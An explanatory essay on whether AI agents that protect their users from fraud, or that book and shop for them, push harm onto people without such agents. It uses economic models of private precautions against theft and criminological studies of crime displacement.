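# Do protective AI agents push harm onto people who have none?

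## Protective agents and the argument that they move harm

A protective agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its principal, to protect them from harm or loss. Some protective agents only give warnings, for example by listening to a phone call and alerting the principal when the caller sounds like a fraudster. Others answer the call themselves, compare prices, bargain with a seller or ring a garage to book an appointment. Their makers design them to serve the principal, but they also affect other people. The effects are greatest for unprotected people, meaning those who face the same harm with no protective agent or a much weaker one.

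The worry that protecting some people moves harm onto others is older than AI. A burglar alarm may prevent a burglary, or it may send the burglar next door. Most of the direct evidence on which happens comes from locks, guards and tracking devices, so much of what anyone can say about AI agents is inferred from those cases.

### What protective agents do at the end of 2026

Google builds several protective agents into Android phones. Scam Detection runs an AI model on the phone, follows the conversation as it happens and warns the principal by sound and vibration. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who demands gift cards to complete a delivery. Sharma's *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the feature worked on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets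 and on some Samsung phones in four countries. A companion feature, Call Screen, picks up calls for the principal. It used to ask callers who they were. An upgrade that month, for the newest Pixels in the United States, lets it ask a vague caller follow-up questions while the principal reads a live transcript and decides whether to answer.

A third Google feature deals with callers who pretend to be someone the principal knows. *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams* (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026) describes how it works. When a contact calls, their phone also sends a silent confirmation signal. If no signal arrives, the principal's phone queries the contact's real phone and displays a warning if that phone is not making a call. Sharma reports that the feature flagged more than a million suspected fake calls between its launch in June 2026 and December. This count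 of warnings does not show how many losses they averted, or whether the callers gave up or dialled somebody else.

Other companies are adding similar tools. In July 2026 Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT and Claude just got a powerful new scam detector* described a way to check suspicious emails and texts inside both chatbots. In November Microsoft was preparing a feature for Teams, its workplace calling software, that would warn people about manipulative callers, as Endicott reported in *That Teams caller claiming to be IT* (2026).

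Shopping and booking agents guard against other losses, such as bad prices, missed slots and wasted afternoons. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) lists travel booking, form filling and negotiation among its tasks. When Muse reached Britain in November, it still needed the principal's approval for each purchase, according to *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (GeekRadar, 2026). Google gave its Gemini assistant a comparable mode the same month. In a company demonstration summarised in *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026), Gemini rang two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment in under five minutes. On another errand, it found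 a discount code worth $10.

It is harder to tell how many people use such agents. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a finding by the National Retail Federation, a trade body, that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their shopping over the last weekend of November. That figure could include people who only ask a chatbot for gift ideas, and Sataua's *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026) notes that most consumers said they did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Access is also uneven. The best call screening works only on certain recent phones in certain countries, Scam Detection is off by default, and Muse charges for heavier use. Many people therefore have no such protection, and displaced harm could fall on them.

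### Three ways an agent can affect other people

An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a person does not count when making a choice. Protective agents can produce both. Google's check on fake calls, for example, works only if caller and recipient both use its phone app, so each person who installs the app also benefits contacts who already have it by making the check available to them. Protective agents can harm other people in three ways.

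One way protective agents can move harm is by turning away an attacker. A fraudster who fails with the person an agent protects tries someone else, so the agent has in effect sent the fraudster to another victim without knowing who that is.

Another involves a limited supply and needs no attacker. If Gemini books the last early slot on Friday, some other driver waits until Monday. The agent has changed only who gets the slots, unless it fills one that would have stayed empty. Current agents have some disadvantages in competing for bookings. Gemini cannot pay a deposit over the phone, as GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains, so the principal has to step in when a restaurant asks for one, and a human caller with a card ready might get the table first.

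The remaining way protective agents could move harm is through prices and terms. An agent that finds every discount code lowers what its principal pays. The seller may absorb the loss or raise the list price for customers who don't look for codes. But if enough buyers compare prices closely, a seller may cut the price for everyone, including people who never compare. Some retailers, including Amazon, block shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

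It helps to keep these routes separate, because a finding about one seldom applies to another. Protection can lead burglars to give up burglary, which leaves everyone better off, but when an agent books a Friday appointment for one person, nobody else can have it.

### The displacement argument

Displacement is harm that reaches one person because protection turned it away from another. The economist Steven Shavell, who modelled private precautions against theft, calls it diversion. The claim that protective agents displace harm rests on four premises:

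1. The attacker's effort is limited, so effort spared on one target goes to another.
2. The attacker can tell who has protection.
3. Unprotected people are acceptable substitutes for protected ones.
4. Attacking the people who remain still pays.

All four look plausible for a fraudster working through a list of phone numbers. Each can fail, though, and the consequences differ.

If a fraudster's effort is not scarce, protecting some people removes harm from them without moving it to anyone else. A fraudster whose software already dials every number in the country was calling the unprotected anyway, so he has no spare calls to redirect when some people stop falling for them. Whether harm moves therefore depends largely on which resource is scarce. Automated dialling costs next to nothing, but some scams need a person to talk to the victim for an hour. If an agent ends such a call in the first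 minute, the fraudster has 59 minutes left to spend on someone else. If AI voices can do the talking, his time becomes less of a constraint too. Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, say that AI tools already help some scams grow.

If protection is invisible instead, the attacker cannot avoid protected people, so he wastes effort on them and earns less per attempt. If he cuts back as a result, unprotected people get fewer attacks too. But he might make more calls to keep his income up, in which case even hidden protection would hurt them. Protection counts as visible if the attacker can detect it early and with little effort. Scam Detection beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes after, so that everyone on the line knows it is running, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*. A fraudster who recognises the beep can hang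 up and try the next number. Fraudsters may do this, but that is a guess based on the product's design, not a measurement.

The premise about substitutes fails when the attacker wants a particular person. Someone after one journalist's messages gains nothing by reading a stranger's. Google's Advanced Protection, a bundle of stricter phone settings, has options meant for people at risk of such targeted attacks, and there is little reason to expect those options to push harm onto other people. A determined attacker may try another method on the same journalist. The protection would then have achieved less than it seemed to, but the harm would still fall on the journalist.

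A change of method can still spread harm when attackers don't target particular victims. Lynch and colleagues say that scammers began to impersonate people's contacts because so many people had stopped answering unknown numbers, but they give no data for the shift. If they are right, one group's caution helped create a scam that also threatens people who were never cautious and who may have no way to check who is calling.

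Some attackers quit when the people without protection are too few, too poor or too wary to attack profitably. Deterrence is a fall in the total number of attacks because attacking pays less. Criminologists use the term "diffusion of benefits" when harm also falls among people or places that the protection did not cover. The two often occur together, but not always. If a gang stops calling protected people and keeps calling everyone else as often as before, it makes fewer attacks in total, but unprotected people are no safer.

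In practice each premise holds to some degree, and a yes-or-no verdict on displacement is of little use. A number does better.

### The displacement ratio

Let R be the harm that protection removes from the protected, and A the harm it adds to the unprotected. The displacement ratio is d = A/R, and total harm falls by R − A = R(1 − d). If d is 0, no harm moves. If d is between 0 and 1, some harm moves but the total still falls. If d is 1, all of it moves and the total doesn't change. If d is above 1, protection increases total harm. If protection also reduces harm to the unprotected, A and d are negative and the total falls by more than R.

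In an invented example, fraudsters cheat 100 of 1,000 people a year, and everyone runs the same 10% risk. Then 800 people get protective agents, and frauds against them fall from 80 to 20, so R is 60. Half of the 60 prevented frauds move to the other 200 people, whose frauds rise from 20 to 50. The ratio of moved to prevented frauds is 30/60, or 0.5, and the total falls by 60 × 0.5 = 30, from 100 to 70.

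The protected now run a risk of 2.5%, while the risk for the unprotected has risen from 10% to 25%. Harm has both fallen overall and moved, and a person who hears only one of these facts will misjudge the agents. The total can fall by almost a third while the risk for the unprotected more than doubles, because the displaced frauds hit a small group.

The table keeps the same agents and changes only the ratio.

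| Displacement ratio d | Frauds among the 800 with agents | Frauds among the 200 without | Total | Risk of the unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/6 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5% |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 25% |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 110 | 130 | 55% |

The bottom row is possible, though it may look perverse. If lacking an agent shows that a person is an easy target, a fraudster may cheat more people in the same number of hours than he did when he called people at random.

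Adding money to the example makes the top row, where the unprotected gain, easier to understand. Suppose a fraudster tries each of the 1,000 people once a year, each attempt costs him $30 in time and expenses, and each success brings in $500. Before the agents arrive, one attempt in ten succeeds, so an attempt brings in $50 on average and he makes a profit. Afterwards, his success rate is 2.5% with the 800 protected people and 10% with the other 200. If he cannot tell them apart, his average success rate is 4% and an attempt brings in only $20, so he loses money and stops. The protected are spared 80 frauds and the unprotected 20, which gives a ratio of −20/80, or −0.25. If he can tell them apart, he drops the 800 and still brings in $50 an attempt from the 200. The agents are equally good in both cases, so whether he stops targeting the 200 or targets only them depends on whether he can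 tell who is protected. Real fraudsters differ in their costs, so some would quit and others would carry on.

The number of frauds, used so far, is a poor measure of harm when a fraud hurts some victims more than others. Suppose the 200 people without agents are poorer, and a fraud does each of them twice as much damage as it does a protected person. The 30 displaced frauds then do as much harm as the 60 prevented ones would have done. The ratio of displaced to prevented harm is 1, so total harm is unchanged even though there are 30 fewer frauds.

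Displacement also biases the most obvious test of whether an agent works, which is to compare people who have it with people who do not. In the main example, the fraud rate is 2.5% among people with agents and 25% among people without them. An evaluator who assumed that everyone would face the 25% rate without agents would conclude that the agents had prevented 180 frauds among their 800 users, or 22.5 percentage points of risk each. The agents actually prevented 60 frauds among those users and 30 across the whole population. Agents that push more harm onto others look better on this test because the displaced harm raises the rate they are compared against. A sound estimate of d requires knowing what would have happened to both groups if nobody had an agent, and a company that monitors only its own customers cannot supply that information for everyone else.

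## Why one person's reason to buy protection differs from everyone's

People deciding whether to buy protection compare its price with the harm it would spare them. They ignore the displacement ratio because displaced harm falls on somebody else. *Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter 1978) discusses how one potential victim's incentive to reduce crime can differ from that of victims as a group. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell 1991) builds a more detailed model, in which thieves decide how much effort to make and a precaution can also limit what a thief takes once inside. The model is about burglary, so any conclusion drawn from it about AI agents is an inference, and some of its assumptions fit them badly.

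### Shavell's model

Many identical households each spend x on precautions. A thief who breaks in takes s(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces the loss by less than the one before. If p is the chance of a break-in, each household wants to minimize its expected loss plus its spending, p·s(x) + x.

The thieves are identical too. Each break-in takes a thief one unit of effort, and each further unit is harder on him than the last. He continues until the burden of the next break-in equals its yield, s(x). When households protect themselves better, the yield falls and he stops sooner. The chance of a break-in therefore depends on how much households in general spend on protection. If there are h households and t thieves who each enter e(x) houses, that chance is p(x) = t·e(x)/h.

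What a household chooses depends on whether thieves can see its precautions. Suppose it is thinking about a safe, which a burglar cannot detect from the street. The household will spend up to the point where

−p(x)s′(x) = 1.

Here s′(x) is the change in the thief's takings when the household spends one more dollar on protection. It is negative, so the left side is the expected saving from that dollar, which Shavell calls the theft reduction effect. The household stops spending when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. It treats p as fixed because its own safe cannot keep a burglar from choosing its house, and one safe among thousands barely changes how much burglary pays.

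Bars on the windows are different, since a thief can see them and go next door. Let p(x|x′) be the chance of a break-in for a household that spends x while all the others spend x′, and let p₁ be the change in that chance when the household alone spends another dollar. The condition becomes

−p₁(x|x)s(x) − p(x)s′(x) = 1.

A household with visible protection also avoids losses because the thief picks another house. This diversion effect makes each dollar of visible protection more attractive to the buyer, so households spend more on visible protection than on hidden protection.

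Now suppose that all the households decide together, as a condominium association might when it votes to put bars on every window. They want to minimise p(x)s(x) + x, but they no longer treat the chance of a break-in as fixed, because their joint decision changes what burglary pays. Their condition is

−p′(x)s(x) − p(x)s′(x) = 1,

where p′(x) is the change in everyone's chance of a break-in when everyone spends one more dollar. The term that contains it is the deterrence effect. There is no diversion term, because when every house has the same bars, nobody's bars send a thief to a neighbour.

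Households that buy hidden protection on their own ignore deterrence, so they always buy less than they would together. Households that buy visible protection on their own also ignore deterrence, but they consider diversion. They buy too much if diversion is worth more to each of them than deterrence is to the group, and too little if it is worth less.

### The conditions in numbers

An invented example shows how far apart these choices can be. Without precautions, a household has a 10% chance of a break-in each year and loses $2,000 if one happens. Every $70 spent on protection halves the loss in a break-in, and thieves' effort is proportional to what a break-in yields. If the protection is visible, a household that spends a dollar more than its neighbours also cuts its own chance of a break-in by 3% of its current level.

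| How households decide | Spending each | Loss in a break-in | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0 | $2,000 | 10% | $200 |
| Separately, hidden protection | $35 | $1,410 | 7.1% | $135 |
| Together | $70 | $1,000 | 5% | $120 |
| Separately, visible protection | $105 | $710 | 3.5% | $130 |

Once a household has spent $35 on hidden protection, another dollar would cut its loss in a break-in by about $14. The chance of a break-in is 7.1%, so that dollar would save about $1 on average, and a household deciding alone stops at $35. If every household spent the extra dollar, the chance of a break-in would also fall, which would be worth roughly another dollar to each of them.

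Households buy too much protection when it is visible. Each expects a dollar to cut its chance of a break-in by 3%, but when every household spends that dollar, the cut is only about 1%, because thieves aren't diverted to neighbours who have bought the same bars. The households have fewer burglaries than if they had decided jointly, but they pay $10 more in total.

The 3% figure matters because below about 1%, households would buy too little visible protection as well. In Shavell's account, the size of the diversion effect depends on how accurately thieves can judge protection. A thief enters the house that looks least protected, but he misjudges each house by some random amount. Diversion shrinks towards zero as these errors grow, and it increases without limit as they disappear, because even slightly more protection than the neighbours have would then send every thief elsewhere.

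Evidence from burglar alarms does not show which effect is larger. In *Alarming Behavior*, Collett-Schmitt estimated that burglary rates in American counties fell only slightly as alarm use rose. That result could come from large deterrence offset by nearly as much diversion, or from a little deterrence with hardly any diversion.

### One device that sells and one that does not

The same conflict arises when one person decides whether to buy protection. Suppose a visible device costs $60 a year and spares its owner $100 of expected harm, but shifts $80 of that harm to the neighbours. The owner comes out $40 ahead and buys it. The owner and neighbours together lose $40, because the device costs $60 and prevents only $20 of harm.

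A hidden device also costs $60. It saves its owner $30 in losses and the neighbours $200, because thieves who can't tell where the devices are give up on the area. Nobody buys one because the buyer would lose $30, even though each purchase would leave the buyer and neighbours $170 better off in total.

If R is the harm a device removes from its owner and d is the displacement ratio, a person gains by buying the device when R exceeds its price, but victims as a group gain only when R(1 − d) exceeds that price. The visible device has a ratio of 0.8, so it reduces total harm, but not by enough to cover its cost. The hidden device has a ratio of −200/30, or about −6.7, which means it also reduces harm to others, but its owner has no reason to care about that benefit.

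An owner might also try to make hidden protection visible. Shavell gives the example of a car window sticker announcing an alarm. The sticker works only while people without the alarm can't get one. The owner then gains by diverting thieves to other cars, but other people may be worse off than if thieves couldn't tell which cars had alarms.

Where people buy too little protection, Shavell suggests that the state subsidise it, for instance by supporting devices that mark people's names on their belongings. Where they buy too much, the state could tax it. Either policy requires the state to know whether people are buying too little or too much, and to observe the precautions they take. It can count alarm sales but can hardly check whether people lock their doors.

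### Whether stolen goods count as a loss

Shavell himself judges precautions differently, by a cost to society that consists of what households spend on precautions plus the effort thieves put into stealing. He leaves out the stolen goods because he treats them as a transfer, in which the thief gains what the household loses. The spending and the effort count because they benefit nobody.

Deterrence is worth as much by this measure as it is to victims, because a thief keeps working until the effort of his last break-in equals what it yields. Preventing a $1,000 theft therefore also saves about $1,000 of effort. Theft reduction, however, no longer counts as a benefit. If a burglar breaks in anyway and a safe keeps the jewellery from him, the safe has only prevented a transfer. The best level of precaution now satisfies −p′(x)s(x) = 1 and is always lower than the level victims would choose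 together. It can be higher or lower than what households buy separately, whether or not thieves can see the protection.

In the table's example, thieves' effort costs half of what they take. Shavell's measure is therefore $100 per household with no protection, $85 when each household spends $35 and $95 when each spends $70. By his standard $35 is the best amount, although victims could lower their own costs further by acting together. This amount exactly matches what households choose for hidden protection because of the assumption that thieves' effort is proportional to their takings.

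Victims' losses are the better measure of whether protective agents move harm between people. A fraudster's gain does nothing for the person whose savings he took, and victims can also lose time and peace of mind, which no fraudster gains. Counting only attackers' effort would understate the harm if AI did most of their work. A gang that took $1 million a year using $10,000 of software would be counted as causing $10,000 of harm, plus whatever people spent on keeping it out.

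Shavell notes that anyone who chooses to count stolen property instead of thieves' costs ends up with the victims' joint goal. Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues (2015), in *Private Protection and Public Policing*, describe this goal, the welfare of honest people, as the most common objective in the law and economics literature.

### When visible protection always hurts others

Shavell leaves open the possibility that people buy too little visible protection, but Hotte and van Ypersele (2008) conclude in *Individual protection against property crime* that visible protection always has a negative externality. In their model, thieves can compare houses, so they have no reason to accept a worse return at one than they could get at another. Visible protection such as bars therefore reduces the effort thieves spend on a house, but not what they earn per unit of effort.

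Thieves put as much effort into a house with hidden protection as they did before it was protected, but they earn less from it, which discourages burglary in general. The benefit goes largely to other people, which is why Hotte and van Ypersele describe the effect as the opposite of diversion.

Their model also implies that when burglary becomes less profitable everywhere, a person can face more of it if protection is visible. Thieves who expect to gain less elsewhere will settle for less at this person's house too, so more of them come. If protection is hidden, thieves cannot choose between houses in this way, and lower profits reduce burglary. A person is therefore worse off among visibly protected neighbours than among neighbours with concealed safes, even if both kinds of protection cost thieves the same amount.

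Hui-Wen and Png (1994), in *Private Security*, find that visible precautions are more likely to divert criminals to other victims, rather than deter them, as the property at risk becomes more valuable and as other victims become easier to reach. They also find that when one potential victim spends more on security, others respond by spending more.

Protection against phone fraud seems to divert fraudsters to other people, at least in scams where the fraudsters' time is scarce, because they can find another victim just by dialling the next number.

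### Where the assumptions fail

Shavell assumes that all households are alike. Baumann and Friehe (2012), in *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*, let households differ in wealth, as real ones do. If the number of thieves is fixed and thieves can see how much each household owns, too many households buy visible protection, because each purchase sends thieves to somebody else. If thieves can't see what a household owns, they can take protection as a clue to its wealth. A camera makes a burglary harder, but it also suggests that there is something worth stealing.

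Baumann and Friehe determine which effect is larger by comparing a thief's expected haul from each group. Suppose unprotected homes hold goods worth $10,000 on average and a thief gets away with half, or $5,000. Homes with cameras hold $40,000 on average and he gets away with a fifth, or $8,000. More thieves then target the homes with cameras. Another household that installs one spreads those thieves over more homes, which helps the others in that group, so too few households buy cameras. If cameras limited the thief to a tenth, he could expect only $4,000 from those homes, and too many households would buy cameras.

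AI agents could reveal wealth in the same way. A caller who reaches a screening assistant found only on the newest phones learns that the owner could afford a new phone. It is unknown whether fraudsters use such clues, but if they do, a visible agent could attract some of the attackers it was meant to deter. The legal scholar Robert Mikos has also argued that shifting crime can sometimes benefit society, because the same loss can hurt some households more than others.

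Even households with the same wealth may choose different levels of protection. *Crime, wealth, and protection*, by Decreuse, Mongrain and van Ypersele, models a thief who enters a neighbourhood and comes across one house at random. With some extra effort he may find a second house, and he then robs whichever offers more. If all the houses were equally well protected, any household could spend slightly more than the rest, and a thief comparing it with another house would always rob the other one. A common level of protection therefore cannot last, and similar households end up spread out between no protection and a maximum.

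When protection varies more between houses, thieves gain more from comparing them. The more thieves compare, the more each household gains by staying better protected than others. Decreuse and colleagues call this a rat race. It is most intense in rich neighbourhoods, and can become so intense that thieves prefer poorer ones. The total amount of crime in the model is fixed, so spending on protection only changes where crime happens. Protective agents sold in several tiers could start a similar race if attackers could tell the tiers apart and chose among victims. If attackers could not tell them apart, a better tier would not lead them to pass over its principal for someone else.

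How much protection deters theft depends partly on whether thieves are all alike. In Shavell's model, all thieves cut back by the same amount when burglary pays less. An extension of Baumann and Friehe's model lets would-be thieves differ in what they could earn lawfully, so a fall in the return to theft drives out those with the best legal alternatives and leaves the others. Hickey and colleagues give thieves different costs of committing a crime, and find that households buy too little protection because they ignore its effect on the number of thieves. Fraudsters surely differ in both respects. A gang using cheap AI voices may carry on at a success rate that would bankrupt a call centre with a payroll, so how much protective agents deter fraud depends on which attackers are close to quitting.

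Shavell also assumes that thieves know from long experience how well protected houses usually are, even when they can't judge a particular one. Safes change slowly enough for thieves to learn this, but an AI agent can improve with a monthly update, and fraudsters may take a while to notice that their calls fail more often. Until they do, hidden protection would waste their effort without discouraging them.

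Shavell's model has no police, so precautions work equally well whatever the state does. That assumption fits window bars but not alarms. *Private protection and public policing* (Hickey, Mongrain and colleagues, 2021) points out that a home alarm is of almost no use in stopping a crime in progress if the police ignore it. The paper's 2015 draft cites that year's burglary at London's Hatton Garden, when an alarm went off and the police dismissed it. A protective agent is like window bars when it persuades its principal to hang up, since nobody else has to act, but like an alarm when it tries to stop a bank transfer, since the bank must respond in time.

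Public protection also affects how much private protection people buy. *Private and Public Security* (Mongrain and Pazzona, 2026) studied police cuts in England and Wales between 2009 and 2019. For every £1 the authorities saved on police officers, spending on private security rose by about £0.41. Private security reduced only property crime, whereas police reduced all types of crime. Household spending on protection may therefore partly reflect cuts in public protection.

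Shavell assumes that households weigh costs and benefits correctly. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in a paper on built-in home security and burglary, suggest that people may protect themselves too little because they are too optimistic about their own risk or fail to keep up careful habits. Such underprotection could offset some of the overspending that diversion encourages. Once an AI agent is running, it removes much of the need for careful habits, but people who underestimate their risk may never switch it on. Google, for example, leaves Scam Detection off by default.

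### When another user costs almost nothing

Shavell's model fits software least well in how it treats cost. Households in the model pay for each extra bit of security, and much of what they can waste is that spending. A protective agent is expensive to develop but probably cheap to provide to one more person, particularly when it runs on a phone they already own.

Suppose the $60 visible device were instead an app that costs $10 a year to supply and sells at that price. The owner would still avoid $100 of harm and the neighbours would still suffer an extra $80, but together they would be $10 better off instead of $40 worse off. If the hidden device also cost $10, its owner would buy it for its $30 of protection alone, and the neighbours would get their $200 of benefit without any subsidy.

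Lowering the cost of the visible device doesn't help the neighbours, who bear the same $80 of harm whether it costs $60 or nothing. When the displacement ratio is above 1, a lower cost makes things worse, because more people will buy protection that increases total harm. With cheap agents, wasted spending therefore matters less than who ends up with the harm. However, prices may stay well above the cost of providing the agents, and even a free agent takes time to set up and supervise.

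A company that serves many people might consider some of the harm that an individual buyer ignores. Collett-Schmitt looked for this among 38 home insurers in Illinois. An insurer gains when a customer's alarm prevents a burglary, but loses if the burglar moves on to another of its customers who has no alarm. The more customers without alarms it has, the smaller the discount it should offer for installing one. On average, the discounts fitted that pattern, though she could not establish it for individual insurers.

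Insurers have this incentive because they pay for their customers' burglary losses. A company that supplies protective agents generally does not pay when a fraudster cheats someone, so even a company with hundreds of millions of users may have little financial reason to care which of them the fraudster calls next.

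## What policing studies show about crime moving elsewhere

When protection turns an attacker away, he moves on to somebody else only if other targets suit him. Criminologists have tested this by giving some streets extra police and counting crimes on nearby streets. They measured crimes such as robbery, burglary, drug dealing and car theft, so applying their results to AI agents is an inference.

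### How offenders switch, and why many do not

A burglar who meets a police patrol can go to another street, return at another hour, pick a different house on the same street, try another way in, or take up shoplifting. Criminologists call these displacement by place, time, target, method and type of crime. Another offender may also take over, as when police arrest a drug dealer and his customers go to a rival.

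Protection can still reduce crime when offenders switch methods. After one scheme closed off the alleys behind a group of houses, burglars gradually broke in through the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. Harm can also fall when offenders switch to a different type of crime, since a hundred picked pockets do less damage than a hundred burglaries.

Many offenders do not switch targets. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a book published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

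Finding another target takes effort, which may not be worthwhile for a small theft. It can also take an offender into an unfamiliar area, where he knows less about the risks and about what there is to steal. Nearby places may also have little worth stealing. Robbers favour places where people cash cheques because those people carry money, and most other places are poor substitutes. After a police crackdown in a London park, prostitutes who had worked there told a researcher that they had stopped because the obvious alternative was too far away.

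### Measuring how much crime moves

The usual method compares three areas: a target area A that gets extra protection, a surrounding area B where displaced crime would probably go, and a control area C that shows the general trend. The criminologists Bowers and Johnson combined the three in a weighted displacement quotient:

(B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

Each letter stands for the number of crimes in that area before (0) or after (1) the protection begins. The bottom of the fraction measures how far crime in the target area fell relative to the trend, and the top measures the same thing for the surrounding area.

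Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, rise from 50 to 54 around it and stay at 200 in the control area. The numerator is 54/200 − 50/200 = 0.02 and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2, so the quotient is −0.1. This means that crime equal to a tenth of the reduction has moved to the surrounding area. The displacement ratio has the opposite sign, so here d = 0.1. A positive quotient means that the surrounding area improved too, and a quotient below −1 means that it worsened by more than the target area improved. If crime in the target area hardly changes, the denominator is close to zero and the quotient is useless.

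The quotient is also misleading if crime moves into the control area. Suppose another 10 of the 40 crimes prevented in the target area had moved to the control area, raising its total to 210. Then 14 of the 40 would have moved, and the true displacement ratio would be 0.35. An evaluator who didn't know this would mistake the 5% rise in the control area for the general trend. He would conclude that without the extra police the target area would have had 105 crimes and its surroundings 52.5. He would credit the police with preventing 45 crimes instead of 40, find that only 1.5 had moved instead of 14, and report a quotient of −0.03.

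The quotient measures movement between places, which researchers have studied far more than other kinds of displacement. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures meant to prevent crime by changing its setting, such as better locks or lighting. Only 14% of the tests for displacement in those evaluations were for switching to other targets, but a third of these detected it. Tests for movement to other places detected it 23% of the time. The higher figure doesn't prove that target switching is more common, because researchers may have tested for it mainly where they already suspected it. But target switching is the kind of displacement that matters most for people without protective agents.

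### What the reviews found

Most of the evidence on movement between places comes from hot spots, which are small places, such as a corner or a block, with an unusual amount of crime. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of extra police attention at such places. Twenty-seven of the studies were randomised trials. In 62 of the tests, crime or disorder fell noticeably. The average improvement was 0.132 standard deviations, a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how much crime normally varies from place to place.)

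Forty tests also measured crime nearby. The results suggested that benefits spread to nearby areas in 29 of them and that crime was displaced there in 11, with an average improvement of 0.086 standard deviations. Only one study, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, found statistically significant displacement. The patrols cut violent street crime by 23% and pushed some of it into nearby areas, though less than they prevented.

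Two earlier reviews found less support for diffusion, but they also found that displacement is not the usual result. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues combined 16 studies in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011) and found no statistically significant change in the surrounding areas, although the trend was towards diffusion. Telep and colleagues combined 20 studies of areas larger than hot spots in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) and found no significant displacement or diffusion. The three reviews share some studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were separate.

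Averages can also hide programmes that reduced one crime nearby and displaced another. During a police operation in Newark, New Jersey, shootings fell in the surrounding blocks, but some robbery seems to have moved there. In Camden, also in New Jersey, violence, burglary and drug crime fell in the areas around a patrolled hot spot, but vehicle crime rose.

Most of these studies were designed to test whether policing worked, with displacement as a side issue. Weisburd and colleagues designed a study in Jersey City to detect displacement. They chose one site known for prostitution and another known for drug dealing, and sent observers to count incidents at each site and in the one or two blocks around it. During six months of intensive policing, prostitution fell by 45% at the first site and drug crime by 58% at the second. Both also fell in the surrounding blocks, after adjustment for citywide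 trends. Arrested offenders said they had not moved, partly because other offenders controlled the alternative areas.

This is good evidence that those two trades did not move round the corner, but both depend on customers who know where to go, and burglars have no customers to lose by moving. The study originally included a burglary hot spot, but the researchers dropped it because the police had not done enough there for a fair test.

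### The economists' objections and the Bogotá trial

Several economists think the reviews are too confident. They first object that evaluators look too close to the target. A count of crimes in the next two blocks will miss a robber who takes a bus across town. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), on police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, criticises earlier research for testing small programmes and considering only their immediate surroundings. Braga and colleagues acknowledge the problem and quote the criminologists Barr and Pease, who argued that if all crime moved, some would scatter so widely that no study could find it.

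Another complaint is that the studies are too small. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, note that the typical hot-spot study has fewer than 30 treated places. They also distrust the precision of the estimates that reviewers combine. In an earlier version of the Braga review, eight of 13 estimates of effects on nearby areas would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Their own trial never reached that precision, even though it was many times larger.

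That trial took place in Bogotá in 2016 and covered 1,919 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. For eight months, the city nearly doubled daily patrol time on 756 of them, from about 92 to 169 minutes. It also assigned 201 segments to better lighting and rubbish collection. Both treatments were assigned at random, and some segments got both. The patrols made no more arrests or seizures than usual, so any offenders they deterred were still free to go elsewhere.

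Patrols reduced crime by about 0.1 per segment over the eight months, compared with an average of 0.74 crimes on the untreated segments in the trial. The patrols and city services prevented about 101 crimes on the treated segments. On segments within 250 metres of a patrolled one, crime rose by 0.017 per segment, or roughly one extra crime for every 60 segments. Residents would not notice a change that small, but across 52,095 such segments it adds up to about 870 crimes, or 914 when the effect of city services is included. The best estimate is therefore a net increase of 813 crimes in Bogotá, or 2%.

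These figures imply a displacement ratio of about 9, but they are much too uncertain to establish one. The 90% confidence interval for the change in total crime runs from a fall of 583 to a rise of 1,720. The estimated effect of patrols on nearby crime also changed sign when the researchers counted the treated segments near each street instead of recording only whether there were any. The trial is better at ruling out large benefits. Blattman and colleagues conclude that the two programmes did not reduce the city's crime by more than 2–3%, and the published version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), lowers that limit to 2%.

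Poor methods can exaggerate displacement as well as hide it. Many of the trial's street segments were close together in the busy centre of Bogotá, so central streets were likely to be near a patrolled one whichever segments were randomly chosen. Simply comparing streets near patrols with streets farther away would partly have meant comparing the centre with quieter districts. When the researchers ignored this problem, their estimate of displacement was much larger and highly significant.

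The trial's most relevant result for fraud is the difference between property and violent crime. The best estimate is that property crimes rose by 990 across the city while violent crimes fell by 177, including a drop of 60 in homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between them is significant at the 10% level. Blattman and colleagues suggest that someone who steals for money still wants money when a patrol appears, whereas if a patrol prevents a drunken fight, the people involved may have no reason to start another one later. Phone fraud is planned and done for money, so if they are right, it should be among the crimes more likely to move elsewhere.

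Braga and colleagues argue that the Bogotá trial's treated and untreated segments were so close together that patrols on one probably affected the other, and that its data mixed robbery, which they class as violent, with property crime. The estimates from Bogotá and the reviews may also be compatible, since the average benefit to nearby areas in the earlier review is just inside the range that the trial could not rule out.

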